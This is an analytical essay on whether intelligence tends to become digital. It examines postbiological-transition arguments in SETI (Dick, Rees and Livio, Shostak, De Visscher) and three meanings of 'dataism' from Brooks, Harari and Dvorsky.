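# Does intelligence tend to become digital? The postbiological transition and the dataism hypothesis

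## What is claimed when people say that intelligence becomes digital?

The postbiological transition is a hypothetical change in which intelligence passes from living tissue to machines. In the digital version, the resulting minds run as software on computers. Futurists forecast this transition for humanity, and some astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) guess that older civilisations have already gone through it. Proponents often add that such minds would want a great deal of computing power, perhaps as much as they could get.

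The postbiological transition and the dataism hypothesis both appear in two sentences that the science writer George Dvorsky published in Gizmodo in May 2017. He was reporting on a paper by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, who suggest that alien civilisations may be lying dormant until the universe is colder. To explain why they would wait, Dvorsky wrote that "an increasing number of futurists, astrobiologists and SETI experts" were starting to think that advanced intelligence "eventually transitions into a digital mode of existence". Once they live inside supercomputers, he wrote, such aliens (or our own distant descendants) "will demand unhindered access to powerful and efficient means of information processing". Dvorsky called this way of life "dataism", a word that already had two other meanings.

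The passage does not distinguish between two claims. The transition thesis is that advanced intelligence, wherever it arises, tends to move from living tissue to computers. The demand thesis is that minds living on computers will seek ever more information processing. Neither implies the other, because a society could move onto computers and want only modest processing, and a biological society could build data centres without end and never move onto them. Sandberg, as quoted by Dvorsky, says that a civilisation should wait *if* it wants to maximise its processing, which leaves the demand thesis open. The prediction that digital beings "will demand" processing is Dvorsky's interpretation.

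Even so, "unhindered" is a weaker word than "unlimited". A civilisation that wants unhindered processing may be content with a modest amount as long as nobody interferes, whereas one that wants unlimited processing has a reason to take apart stars. The forecasts that make the demand thesis interesting to astronomers depend on a demand for something close to unlimited processing.

Dvorsky also cited no survey for the "increasing number" of experts. The closest survey came later, in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), for which Caviola and Saad questioned 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such systems are possible in principle and 73% that one will ever be created. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already find the subject plausible or important. The answers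 also don't show that respondents expect intelligence to become digital, since a person could give both estimates and still expect biological minds to remain in control indefinitely.

### Possible, usual or inevitable

Writers state the transition thesis at different strengths. The weakest version is that some society could end up with its leading minds on computers. A stronger version is that most societies that last long enough make this move, and the strongest is that every society that survives inevitably does. Each version can cover our own future alone or every civilisation anywhere, which gives six claims that need different evidence. One working digital mind would largely establish that the move is possible. Even a complete transition on Earth could not show that the move is usual elsewhere, because Earth is a sample of one. A single long-lived society that had the option and declined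 it would show that the move is not inevitable.

Caviola and Saad's respondents addressed only whether digital minds are possible, and only those created by a civilisation from Earth. Most SETI writers make stronger claims. An essay in Scientific American suggests that human-level organic intelligence may be "generically, just a brief phase", meaning that the transition usually happens wherever such intelligence arises. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider writes that the move to synthetic intelligence "may be a general pattern" across the cosmos. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, finds it "reasonable to assume" that any extraterrestrial intelligences that exist now have already gone through a comparable transition.

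The "may" in these sentences expresses doubt about a bold claim without making the claim itself modest. "Perhaps nearly every civilisation goes digital" is a much broader claim than "some civilisation could", even if it is believed only tentatively.

### Four words and four hard cases

A *digital* system handles information in discrete symbols, normally zeros and ones, which another machine can copy exactly. An *artificial* system is one that somebody designed. A *postbiological* system is no longer based on living tissue. This term is broader than *digital* because it also covers analogue machines, which work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans, by biology or by design, that differs so much from them that it no longer counts as human. Aliens can be postbiological but not posthuman, which is why Dvorsky's sentence mentions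 both.

A *digital mind*, finally, is a mind that runs as software on a computer, whether engineers built it from scratch or copied it from a brain. (Caviola and Saad's definition is narrower. A program that outperformed people at everything and felt nothing would not count for them.)

The words come apart when applied to particular cases.

| Case | Digital mind? | Artificial? | Postbiological? | Posthuman? |
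|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a brain implant | No | In part | No | Not unless the change is very large |
| An upload (software copied from a person's brain) | Yes | In part | Yes | Depends how far it drifts from the original |
| An AI trained from scratch | Yes, if it has a mind | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A computer made of living neurons | No | Yes | No | No |

The implant is the easiest of these to classify. Its chip may be digital, but the person's thinking still happens in tissue. An upload is harder to classify, because engineers make the medium but the pattern comes from someone's life, and on its first day it might think exactly as that person did. Whether an AI trained from scratch is posthuman depends on how broadly we interpret "descended by design". In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) extends even the term "humanity" to our artificial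 offspring.

The living-neuron computer is the hardest to describe in the usual terms, and one of the best-known advocates of the transition expects something like it. In *Designed Intelligence* (2015), the physicist Paul Davies predicts that the line between artificial and natural will soon "melt away" as designers grow neural circuitry from genetically modified cells. Such intelligence would be designed and might far exceed ours, but it would be neither digital nor postbiological. A forecast that designed minds will overtake evolved ones therefore doesn't imply that minds will become software, and Dvorsky's "digital" is narrower than much of what the experts had been saying.

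A similar gap exists within transhumanism, the movement that aims to overcome human physical and mental limits through technology. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, reports a distinction between a "carbon-based" wing, which hopes to enhance the body, and a "silicon-based" wing, which looks to machine minds. If the carbon-based wing succeeds, the resulting posthumans could remain entirely biological.

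### Three routes

Writers on the transition describe three ways it could happen. In the first, replacement, people build machines that eventually surpass them, and control passes to the machines. No human mind becomes digital. Intelligence on the planet changes its medium only in the sense that the leading minds are now machines.

In uploading, engineers would copy a brain's structure and activity into software that is meant to continue the person. Dick attributes this idea to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 predicted that the takeover would happen without hostility from the machines, through humans who willingly have their brains scanned and then live as programs. Like replacement, uploading requires computers that can support minds. It also requires a technique for copying brains and some reason to think that the copy is the same person.

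In gradual merging, people add devices or redesigned tissue until most of their thinking happens outside the original brain, and no single moment marks the transition. Dick's timetable has human-machine hybrids appearing between 100 and 1,000 years after a civilisation enters the computer age. Davies lists merging as one of three possible futures. In the second, humans decline enhancement and accept a subordinate place, and in the third, they enhance themselves but remain inferior to the designed minds. Merging supports the transition thesis only if the biological part eventually disappears, and a hybrid that remained part tissue and part machine for a million years would count against it.

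Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected AI produced by machine learning to become capable of it first. If they are right, replacement could be under way before uploading is available to anyone.

### The Fermi question

Much of the interest in the transition thesis comes from the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos where everybody was. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had considered the problem decades earlier, according to *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025). By Dick's estimate, intelligence could have arisen in our galaxy four to five billion years ago. A civilisation with space travel should be able to settle the galaxy in a few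 million years, so there has been time for it to happen many times over. Perhaps nobody is out there, or something stops civilisations before they spread, or they exist in a form that we fail to notice. The transition thesis appeals to people who favour the last answer, since software need not settle planets or send radio greetings. But it can also make the puzzle harder, because machines should tolerate long voyages better than animals do. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes the related point that a computational civilisation could keep most of its activity close to home and still send cheap probes to nearby stars.

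### From Butler to Davies

The idea of machine successors is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote a letter to the Press, a Christchurch newspaper, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler compared the rapid improvement of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines would one day keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, on the whole kindly, and their supremacy was only "a question of time". Butler predicted this outcome but did not approve of it. Although he described the successors as calm, blameless and glorious, he called for war against them and the destruction of every machine.

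Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway extended the argument beyond Earth in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966). Their machines were computers, and Arthur C. Clarke, in *The Mind of the Machine*, quotes their assertion that a general-purpose digital computer can think "in every sense of the word". In a passage that Dick reproduces, they argued that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to complete domination by them. The only escape they could see was to keep the automata stupid, and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. Their claim applies only to societies that build such machines, and leaves open how many do.

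In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called the coming world "postbiological", with humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Dick's 2003 paper extended the idea to the whole universe, arguing that most intelligence is probably already postbiological. By 2015 the idea had a place in mainstream SETI. The SETI Institute's account of a three-day symposium that September on extraterrestrial life and post-biological intelligence includes a sentence that could be Butler's: "We are engineering our successors." The symposium is evidence of interest in the idea, but little evidence of how many researchers agree with it.

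The boldest statement in this line is in Davies's book *The Eerie Silence* (2010). Jeff Foust, in a review of *The Eerie Silence*, reports that Davies considers biological intelligence "transitory" and holds that it would inevitably give way to machine intelligence. On page 162, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Eerie Errors*, Davies adds that a powerful network with no sense of self would have "an enormous advantage over human intelligence", since it could redesign itself and merge with other systems without fear. These successors are not a population of uploaded people. (Hanson objects that a mind can expect to change a great deal and still cherish its identity.)

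Davies's claim is also conditional, in that biological intelligence must give way to machines *if* it arises at all. According to Leslie Mullen's article on the book *The Eerie Silence* (2010), Davies finds nothing in the laws of physics or chemistry that makes life inevitable, and takes seriously the possibility that life on Earth is a fluke. Foust adds that Davies, speaking as a scientist, concludes that we are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) explicitly makes postbiological intelligence depend on life having started, since it is by definition a transition from something biological. Someone can therefore believe that every civilisation must make this transition and also that only one civilisation exists.

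The demand thesis has less precedent in this history. Dick supposes that postbiological beings would be driven to improve their knowledge and intelligence, which is related to wanting more processing but is not the same. Davies, as Foust reports, thinks that machine intelligence might withdraw into its own cyberspace and lose interest in the physical universe. Such a mind might still want more computing power, but at some point it would have to attend to its physical energy supply.

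### What the two theses depend on

The transition thesis depends on these questions:

- Can anything other than a living organism be intelligent, or have a mind? *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) sets out the view, which it associates with the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, that something in the biological process may rule this out. In that case only enhanced biological minds could surpass ours.
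- Are computers enough better than brains, at the things that matter to a civilisation, to make the move worthwhile?
- Would an upload be the person who was copied? Only the uploading route needs a yes.
- Does anything push civilisations towards greater intelligence? The theologian Ted Peters (2016), in *Outer space and cyber space*, counts this among four assumptions that the search for machine intelligence in space borrows from transhumanism, and objects that evolutionary biologists do not support it.
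- Could a society see the option, refuse it, and keep refusing for thousands of years?
- Do technological civilisations last long enough for any of this to happen?

The demand thesis needs answers to a different set:

- What would digital minds want, and would more processing always help them get it?
- Is there an amount beyond which more processing stops being worth its cost?
- How much processing do the laws of physics allow, and does it pay to wait for a colder universe?
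- Would rivals, or a shared authority, hold such minds back?
- If they did seek ever more, what should we expect to see in the sky?

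## What does "dataism" mean?

In a 2013 New York Times column, David Brooks used "dataism" for the habit of trusting data as a guide to decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in his book *Homo Deus* (2016), used it for a creed in which the flow of information is the highest value. Dvorsky later used it for a way of life among minds inside computers.

### Brooks, Harari and Dvorsky

Brooks called "data-ism" the rising philosophy of the day in a column that the Las Vegas Sun reprinted. He thought the new ability to gather huge amounts of data came with the assumptions that people should measure everything they can, that data is "a transparent and reliable lens" which filters out emotion and ideology, and that it will help us foretell the future. Brooks did not fully share these assumptions and said he had started out sceptical. But he praised data for correcting intuitions. For example,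 politicians believe that advertising wins elections, but political scientists who studied the 2004 campaign found that running 1,000 more commercials than an opponent in a county brought an advantage of only 0.19 percent of the vote. He also praised data for revealing patterns that nobody had noticed, such as the tendency of confident people to say "I" less often. He left open whether data would transform prediction, writing "We'll see". Two months later, in *What You'll Do Next*, Brooks (2013) wrote that most advocates understand that data is "a tool, not a worldview".

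Dataism, as Harari defines it in *Homo Deus* (reproduced in the study guide LitCharts), is the worldview that everything that exists is part of a flow of data and that a thing is worth as much as "its contribution to data processing". On this view, humans are tools for building an "Internet-of-All-Things" that may spread from Earth across the galaxy and eventually the universe, and they will merge into it. In the abstract of his Cambridge lecture *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari (2016) wrote that believers regard this project as humanity's "cosmic vocation".

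Harari is describing what believers think ought to happen, whereas Dvorsky is predicting what certain beings will want, though both versions are cosmic in scale. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, whom Dvorsky interviewed for the same Gizmodo article, used the word slightly differently, to mean neglecting the physical world in favour of computation. He warned that something in "objective reality" might then harm those who neglected it. He also suggested that opportunistic aliens who were not dataists could attack those who were, so he evidently thinks some advanced civilisations would choose not to adopt dataism.

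Someone can hold any one of the three views without the others. A doctor who trusts statistics over instinct is a dataist in Brooks's sense, but presumably thinks the data matter because the patients do, and may never have heard of uploading. Someone else could believe that information ought to flow as widely as possible and still doubt that data predict very much. We also couldn't infer from this belief what minds in computers will want, unless those minds shared it. A digital mind could reject both of the older views and use enormous amounts of processing for private daydreams, ignoring statistics and sharing nothing, which a dataist of Harari's kind would consider close to a sin.

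### Harari's argument

Harari's version comes with an argument that humans will lose their special place, and this links dataism to predictions of machine succession. The steps are:

1. Organisms are algorithms.
2. The value of a thing lies in what it contributes to data processing.
3. Machines that process data better than humans are coming.
4. Therefore humans lose their special standing.

The conclusion depends only on steps 2 and 3. If value lies in data processing and machines do it better, humans rank lower whether or not they are algorithms. Step 1 matters because it supports step 3. In a shorter argument quoted by a hostile blog, wmbriggs, Harari says that organisms are algorithms and that a calculator's material does not affect its calculations, since two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms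 can do things that other algorithms will never match or surpass. Refuting "organisms are algorithms" removes one reason to expect machines to surpass humans, but they might do so anyway.

Harari defines an algorithm as "a methodical set of steps" for making calculations, resolving problems and reaching decisions (quoted in Public Discourse's *Algorithmic Man*, 2018). Taken literally, step 1 is then confused, because an organism is no more a set of steps than a cake is a recipe. A more charitable reading is that organisms carry out algorithms. This could mean that rules can describe what an organism does, which is a modest claim and often true, or that following the rules is all there is to being an organism, which is far more controversial. (Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit, but few people think the planet is calculating.) Harari needs something close to the controversial version.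 In the passage that LitCharts reproduces, he supports it by calling it "current scientific dogma", although he grants that the reader may not agree. Public Discourse complains that *Homo Deus*, despite its title, is less about the future than about this thesis on the nature of life.

The abacus example does not settle the matter either. We care only about the answer to a sum, and a wooden abacus gives the same answer as a plastic one. Whether a mind is like a sum in this respect is a separate philosophical question. Calculators made from different materials also differ in speed and cost, so the example removes at most one supposed barrier to machine superiority.

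Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Harari gives the dataists' reasoning for it in one sentence: if life is the movement of information, and if life is good, then we should "extend, deepen and spread" the flow of information in the universe. This doesn't follow. Music is a movement of air, and music is good, but that is no reason to want more wind. Even if every flow of information had some value, other things might have value too, and more information flow might not always be better.

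The dataists also misdescribe the view they hope to replace. According to Harari's summary, quoted in ArtsJournal's *As Machines Learn To Think, Humans Will Be Redundant*, humans used to be special because they were "the most sophisticated data processing system in the universe". Humanists have more often said that people matter because they can suffer, love and choose, which people can still do even if a machine processes data better.

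Step 3 has held up best, since AI systems now surpass people at a growing number of intellectual tasks. Harari's own version is more specific. In the Cambridge abstract, he wrote that dataists believe someone with enough biometric data and computing power could build an external algorithm that understands us much better than we understand ourselves. This prediction depends on how much information people give up as well as on general ability, since a system could be far better at mathematics than any of its users and still have almost no information about them.

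"Special standing" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. The Sydney Review of Books' *A Big History of the Future* describes Harari's forecast of a "useless class" dominated by highly intelligent but non-conscious algorithms. These people would have lost economic usefulness and power, but only step 2 supports the further claim that they would be worth less. Most societies already distinguish usefulness from worth when people are too old or too ill to work.

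### Does Harari believe it?

Harari describes the dataist scale of values without endorsing it. In *Homo Deus* he attributes it to others with phrases such as "Dataism declares" and "According to Dataism". He said so more directly in the Noema interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." (By singularity he means the point beyond which technology makes everything we know about humans and the world irrelevant.) He is less detached about the biology, which he presents as what scientists currently think, though he acknowledges in *Homo Deus* that organisms may not be algorithms after all.

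Harari predicts in his own voice that authority will pass from humans to algorithms. He told Noema that authority first lay with God, then, under humanism, with people's feelings, and is now moving to companies that hold data. This could happen even if step 3 were false. Harari thought there was "a good chance" that the superior wisdom of algorithms would be "just a myth", but expected people to believe in it and hand over authority anyway. His example is a company that turns down a job applicant because an algorithm rejected them, and cannot explain why. He also expected most people to give up their privacy for better health care. A society could therefore live by dataist rules even if hardly anyone in it thought that information flow was the highest good.

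In his later book *Nexus* (2024), Harari is much more hostile to the idea that more information is better. He attacks what he calls the naive view of information, which holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. He calls this the semi-official ideology of the computer age and quotes Barack Obama telling an audience in Shanghai in 2009 that freer flows of information make a society stronger. His main counterexamples are Nazism and Stalinism, which were powerful networks held together by delusions. He adds that facts do not settle values. Scientists who discover a new pathogen may develop a vaccine or, if they or their rulers are racists, a weapon.

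*Nexus* also changes what Harari means by information. The Kirkus review of the book quotes him as saying that most information "is not an attempt to represent reality" and that it creates new realities by tying things together, so lies and fictions count as information too. Wink's (2025) reading notes infer that it is more useful to ask how well information connects people than how well it represents history. Harari still thinks that some information connects people by describing part of reality accurately.

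None of this quite refutes the creed in *Homo Deus*. Holders of the naive view want information because they expect it to bring truth and wisdom, and the history of delusional networks is evidence against that expectation. A strict dataist wants information to flow for its own sake, and so could accept all of Harari's examples, including the Stalinist bureaucracy, which moved a great deal of paper. But few people would find the creed attractive in this form, so Harari removes much of its appeal by undermining the naive view.

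### Three things called information

Brooks, Harari and Dvorsky are also not talking about the same quantity. "Information" can refer to at least three.

One is the measure that the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to work out how much traffic a communication channel can carry. It depends only on how unpredictable a message is. If a source sends symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its information per symbol, in bits, is

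H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads gives none. The formula does not depend on what the message is about.

Meaningful content is what a message means to someone who can interpret it. It can be true or false, important or trivial. Computation performed is the number of logical operations a machine carries out, regardless of their purpose. Three extreme cases show how these quantities differ.

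| Case | Shannon information | Meaningful content | Computation performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stream of random noise | As much as the channel can carry | None | None needed |
| An archive that nobody reads | A large, fixed store | A great deal | None |
| A computer repeating one sum for ever | None after the first answer | One fact | Endless |

Brooks is interested in meaningful content, since a column of figures can guide a decision only if it is about something. The minds Dvorsky describes want computation. In defining dataism, Harari ties value to a contribution to "data processing" in one passage and to "information flow" in another, but something can involve much of one and little of the other. A memo forwarded to a thousand inboxes involves a lot of flow and almost no processing, while a sealed computer that spends a year on one theorem does a great deal of processing and sends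 out almost nothing.

Dataism has absurd consequences if we apply any of these measures strictly. If the supreme value is information flow in Shannon's sense, we should fill every cable with random noise. If it is computation, the computer that repeats the same sum forever is doing something of great value. A dataist can reasonably reply that only worthwhile information counts, or only processing that achieves something. But judging what is worthwhile requires some other standard, so information flow is no longer the supreme value.

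### Van Dijck and Han

The best-known scholarly criticisms of dataism mostly address Brooks's sense of the word, or a related but more sinister one. In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, the media scholar José van Dijck (2014) defines dataism as a widespread belief that online data can objectively measure and track human behaviour, together with trust in the companies and agencies that handle the data. Van Dijck objects that data always need interpretation. One of her examples is a study of people who typed "home mortgage" into a search engine. Over the next six months their searches moved on to insurance and taxes, then furnishings, then pools and patio accessories. She argues that the researchers found this pattern because they had implicitly asked what new homeowners need to buy, a question that suits advertisers.

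The best reply is that a question determines where researchers look, but not what they find. The pattern could have been different, and anyone can check whether it holds for next year's buyers. An example in Brooks's column supports both sides. He cited basketball research by Thomas Gilovich, Amos Tversky and Robert Vallone as proof that hot streaks are an illusion. The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later showed that the study's method was biased against finding streaks. When they corrected for this, they found evidence of streaks in the study's own shooting data. So the original conclusion depended on how the data were analyzed, as van Dijck would expect. But better statistics exposed the mistake, which intuition alone could not have done.

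This reply does not address her point about trust. She cites research in which Facebook "likes" predicted users' sexual orientation, religion and political views. If such predictions are accurate, people have more reason to worry about who holds the data.

The philosopher Byung-Chul Han criticizes dataism more broadly, arguing that its claim to have left ideology behind is itself an ideology. He argues that a person's sense of self depends on stories, which data can't form however much of it accumulates, so someone who records every heartbeat and calorie is no closer to knowing who they are. He also objects that a correlation shows that two things tend to occur together without explaining why.

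Han is right that a list of measurements is not an autobiography, but a person can have both, and a diabetic who tracks blood sugar rarely does so to find a sense of self. His criticism applies only to people who think data should replace every other kind of understanding. Brooks is not one of them, although Han presents him as a prophet of dataism and quotes his 2013 column without the part where Brooks says he is sceptical. In his follow-up column, Brooks shared part of Han's worry, writing that people who replace "the narrative with the empirical" will have trouble thinking about responsibility and morality.

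### The missing motive

Neither critic addresses Dvorsky's sense, which is a prediction about motives and so needs a different kind of evidence. Sandberg comes closest to supplying some. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that an old civilisation which had finished exploring would mostly have "internal 'cultural' things to do", and that these "can be regarded as information processing". They can, but that doesn't show that the civilisation would want to maximise information processing. Eating can be regarded as chemistry, yet people don't eat to maximise the number of chemical reactions. A mind that enjoys composing music has a reason to want the processing the music requires, but it has a reason to want more only if it wants more music, or better music that takes more processing.

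The older senses of dataism do not fill this gap. Trust in data gives a mind reason to process more when further analysis would improve a decision it has to make, which may not be very often. Harari's creed would give a stronger reason, but only to minds that accepted it, and he offers no argument that aliens or uploads would. A motive for minds of any origin would have to move both an upload who still worries about her grandchildren and an alien machine with goals no human has thought of. Processing would have to be useful for nearly everything such minds might want, or there would have to be some reason why minds that last end up wanting it for its own sake.

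## Why do some scientists think most intelligence is no longer biological?

Nobody has detected an alien mind, so there are no data on how many of them are machines. The argument that most are machines is based on time, and Dick's 2003 paper contains its fullest version. If technological civilisations last much longer than they take to build machines cleverer than themselves, most that exist at any moment should already have built such machines. Dick calls the result a postbiological universe, although it still includes some biological intelligence, such as ours.

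### Age, survival and the Intelligence Principle

Dick first estimates how old a civilisation could be. He takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and supposes that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago, when there were enough heavy elements to make rocky planets. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. The estimates he collects from other astronomers range from 1.7 to 8 billion years. These figures don't all measure the same thing (1.7 billion is Ray Norris's estimate of the median age of a civilisation, not the maximum), but even the lowest is far longer than the century or so that humans have had radio.

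Our own history is the only evidence of whether civilisations survive to such an age, and it shows that one with radio can last at least 100 years. Dick thinks they usually last much longer, though he says only that this is probable. He argues that individual societies have often collapsed, but civilisation as a whole has lasted five thousand years, and part of it would probably survive even a nuclear war. He takes natural disasters more seriously. An asteroid or comet large enough to bring down civilisation may strike every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen every few tens of millions of years. A civilisation that could prevent such disasters, or that had settled in space, might last for billions of years.

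In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) calculate that if intelligent life is common, the absence of any contact limits the lifespan of technological civilisations to about 5,000 years in the most optimistic scenario. This is an upper bound, not a prediction.

Dick's third premise is that culture changes much faster than bodies do. The human brain has had the same capacity for 100,000 years, whereas a few thousand years of cultural change can transform a civilisation. Dick explains the direction of this change with the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that chose not to improve its intelligence would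 do so "at its own peril", because a more intelligent competitor could displace it, much as *Homo sapiens* displaced other human species. Genetic engineering might also raise intelligence, but only within the limits of the brain's structure, so Dick expects AI to matter most. He assumes that machines can equal human minds, and finds this more plausible the longer a civilisation has had to work on the problem.

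These premises give him a timetable, which starts when a civilisation enters the computer age.

| Lifetime of the civilisation | Stage | Prospects for contact |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 years | Biological | Radio contact possible, but civilisations scarce |
| 100 to 1,000 years | Hybrid of machine and biology | A mixture of techniques |
| Over 1,000 years | Postbiological | Direct radio contact unlikely |

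If we count from 1945, humanity is due to leave the biological stage in about 2045.

### One civilisation in a million

Dick concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological. He gets this figure by comparing a biological phase of about a thousand years with a lifetime of about a billion. But a ratio of times gives a share of civilisations only if new civilisations appear at a steady rate and have done so for long enough. We also need to allow for those that never make the change. The share is then

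biological share = B / (B + fP)

where B is the average length of the biological phase, f is the fraction of civilisations that make the change, and P is the average length of the phase after it. Dick's calculation has no f, which amounts to setting it at 1.

| Assumptions | B (years) | f | P (years) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All change, and the machines last a billion years | 1,000 | 1 | 1 billion | One in a million |
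| 1% change, and the rest soon die out | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 billion | One in 10,000 |
| The same, but the machines last only 100,000 years | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | One half |
| 1% change, and the rest last 10 million years each | 9.9 million | 0.01 | 1 billion | About one half |
| All change, but no civilisation lasts beyond 5,000 years | 1,000 | 1 | 4,000 | One fifth |

Even if 99 civilisations in 100 never build successors, machines still predominate overwhelmingly, provided that the 99 die out quickly and the machines last. Dick's conclusion is much less robust if societies can refuse the change and survive. If the 99 that refuse last ten million years each, biological and machine civilisations are about equally common, even though the machine civilisations last a hundred times as long. The formula also counts civilisations regardless of population, so it does not measure what share of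 individual minds are biological.

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) tried to include more of the uncertainty by running the Drake equation 100,000 times with randomly chosen values. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form by the chances of planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by how long civilisations last. He added the chance that a civilisation builds AI, and assumed that AI lasts longer, with a median of a million years against a thousand for biological civilisations. The median results were similar, at 0.46 biological and 0.68 artificial intelligences in the galaxy. Yet he reports a 48% chance that AI dominates the galaxy, against 16% for biology, and a 99.5% chance that AI dominates the observable universe.

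These lopsided results come from De Visscher's rule that a region containing any AI counts as dominated by AI, however many biological civilisations it also contains. He uses this rule because he expects machines to spread much faster. A region as large as the observable universe almost certainly contains an AI somewhere, so the rule nearly guarantees that AI will count as dominant there. When he gave both kinds of intelligence the same range of lifetimes, biological intelligences outnumbered artificial ones by about a hundred to one, but AI still "dominated" the galaxy in 48% of cases, against 29% for biology. Anyone who doubts that machines would spread so quickly has little reason to accept these percentages.

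### Limits on brains and a short window

The cosmologist Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio reached a similar conclusion in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (*Scientific American*, 2023), without mentioning an Intelligence Principle. They argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and that we may already be close to those limits. Electronic computers have no such limits, so machines should end up far ahead. This would explain why very high intelligence is artificial wherever it exists, but Rees and Livio still have to assume that societies able to build such machines usually do.

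In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles gives a different reason why biological intelligence stalls. He argues that once language and culture hold large groups together, natural selection no longer acts on intelligence, so no species anywhere will naturally evolve minds much better than ours. This is doubtful, because people in such groups still differ in how many children they have, and some of those differences are inherited. Miles accepts that alien technology could be far ahead of ours. If he is right about evolution, a species that wanted much better minds would have to design them.

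Human technological civilisation is at most a few thousand years old, and Rees and Livio think inorganic intelligence may overtake us within a century or two and then persist for billions of years. Life elsewhere would not have developed in step with life on Earth, and around an older star it could have had a head start of a billion years. So we would be very unlikely to find another civilisation during its brief organic phase.

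These scientists expect machines to last partly because machines need so little. Electronic minds could do without liquid water or an atmosphere, and might prefer zero gravity for building very large structures, so a Scientific American article suggests looking for them in deep space. Leaving planets behind would protect them from the asteroid impacts on Dick's list. But a civilisation of hardy machines could still end through war or a flaw in its own design. No computer has yet run for a hundred years, so a lifetime of a billion years is a very long extrapolation.

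Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, argues in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009) that a species develops synthetic intelligence soon after it invents the technology for communicating across space. Astronomers who search habitable planets for biological civilisations may therefore be chasing "a very short-lived prey". In a 2016 talk, which Wall (2016) reported in *Electronic E.T.*, he pointed out that humans invented radio in about 1900 and the computer in 1945. Any society that we could hear must also have invented radio, and he expects it to invent its successors within a few centuries. He imagines a gradual merger, which he compares to putting an engine in a horse to make it faster, then soon deciding to get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. Further improvement would be quick, because each machine could design a better one, whereas Darwinian evolution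 relies on random variation.

Shostak is right that it doesn't matter whether true AI arrives in 2100 or 2250. If machine civilisations last a billion years, the biological share is tiny whether the biological phase lasts 300 years or 3,000. It matters much more whether nearly every society with radio builds machine successors and whether those successors last. His only evidence on these points is the human example, and our own transition has not happened yet. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch reports in Air & Space Magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* that Shostak called a 2015 version of the argument "a very speculative talk".

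These writers disagree about how the machines would behave. De Visscher expects them to travel through the galaxy at a significant fraction of the speed of light. Rees and Livio think they may lead quiet, contemplative lives, because natural selection would no longer favor aggression. Milan Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that the transition would remove most, if not all, biological motives. Dick, however, supposes that machines would still be driven to improve their intelligence. He thinks competition is the main pressure that makes societies do this, so machines that no longer competed would have lost that pressure.

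### No theory and only one planet

The most serious objection to Dick's argument, which he raises himself, is that social scientists have no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve. In an older model, associated with Herbert Spencer, societies progress through definite stages from simple to complex, but most social scientists consider this too simplistic. In Darwinian models, ideas vary and compete with no particular direction, but even the more mathematical of these models cannot yet make quantitative predictions. Dick describes the Intelligence Principle as a hybrid of the two. Like Spencer's model, it assumes that cultures evolve in a particular direction. Dick's argument depends on this assumption more than any other, but most social scientists have abandoned it.

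Without a theory, he says, we can only extrapolate current trends, and we cannot predict even our own culture in the near future. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that if civilisations typically last more than 1,000 years, they will "almost certainly" have produced a postbiological universe. In his closing paragraph, he more cautiously calls a postbiological universe a real possibility, and perhaps a probability.

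The trends also give the principle less support than they seem to. People and governments seek knowledge because it brings them advantages. But Dick says he is mainly concerned with the intelligence of the species, which by his own account has not changed for 100,000 years. Throughout recorded history, cultures have added to their knowledge but had no way to raise their intelligence, so they provide hardly any evidence about what societies do once they can. When Dick considers whether moral objections or regulation might hold the technology back, he answers that they may lose their force as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but this assumes the principle is true. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury likewise adopted the principle as a starting point in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* rather than testing it.

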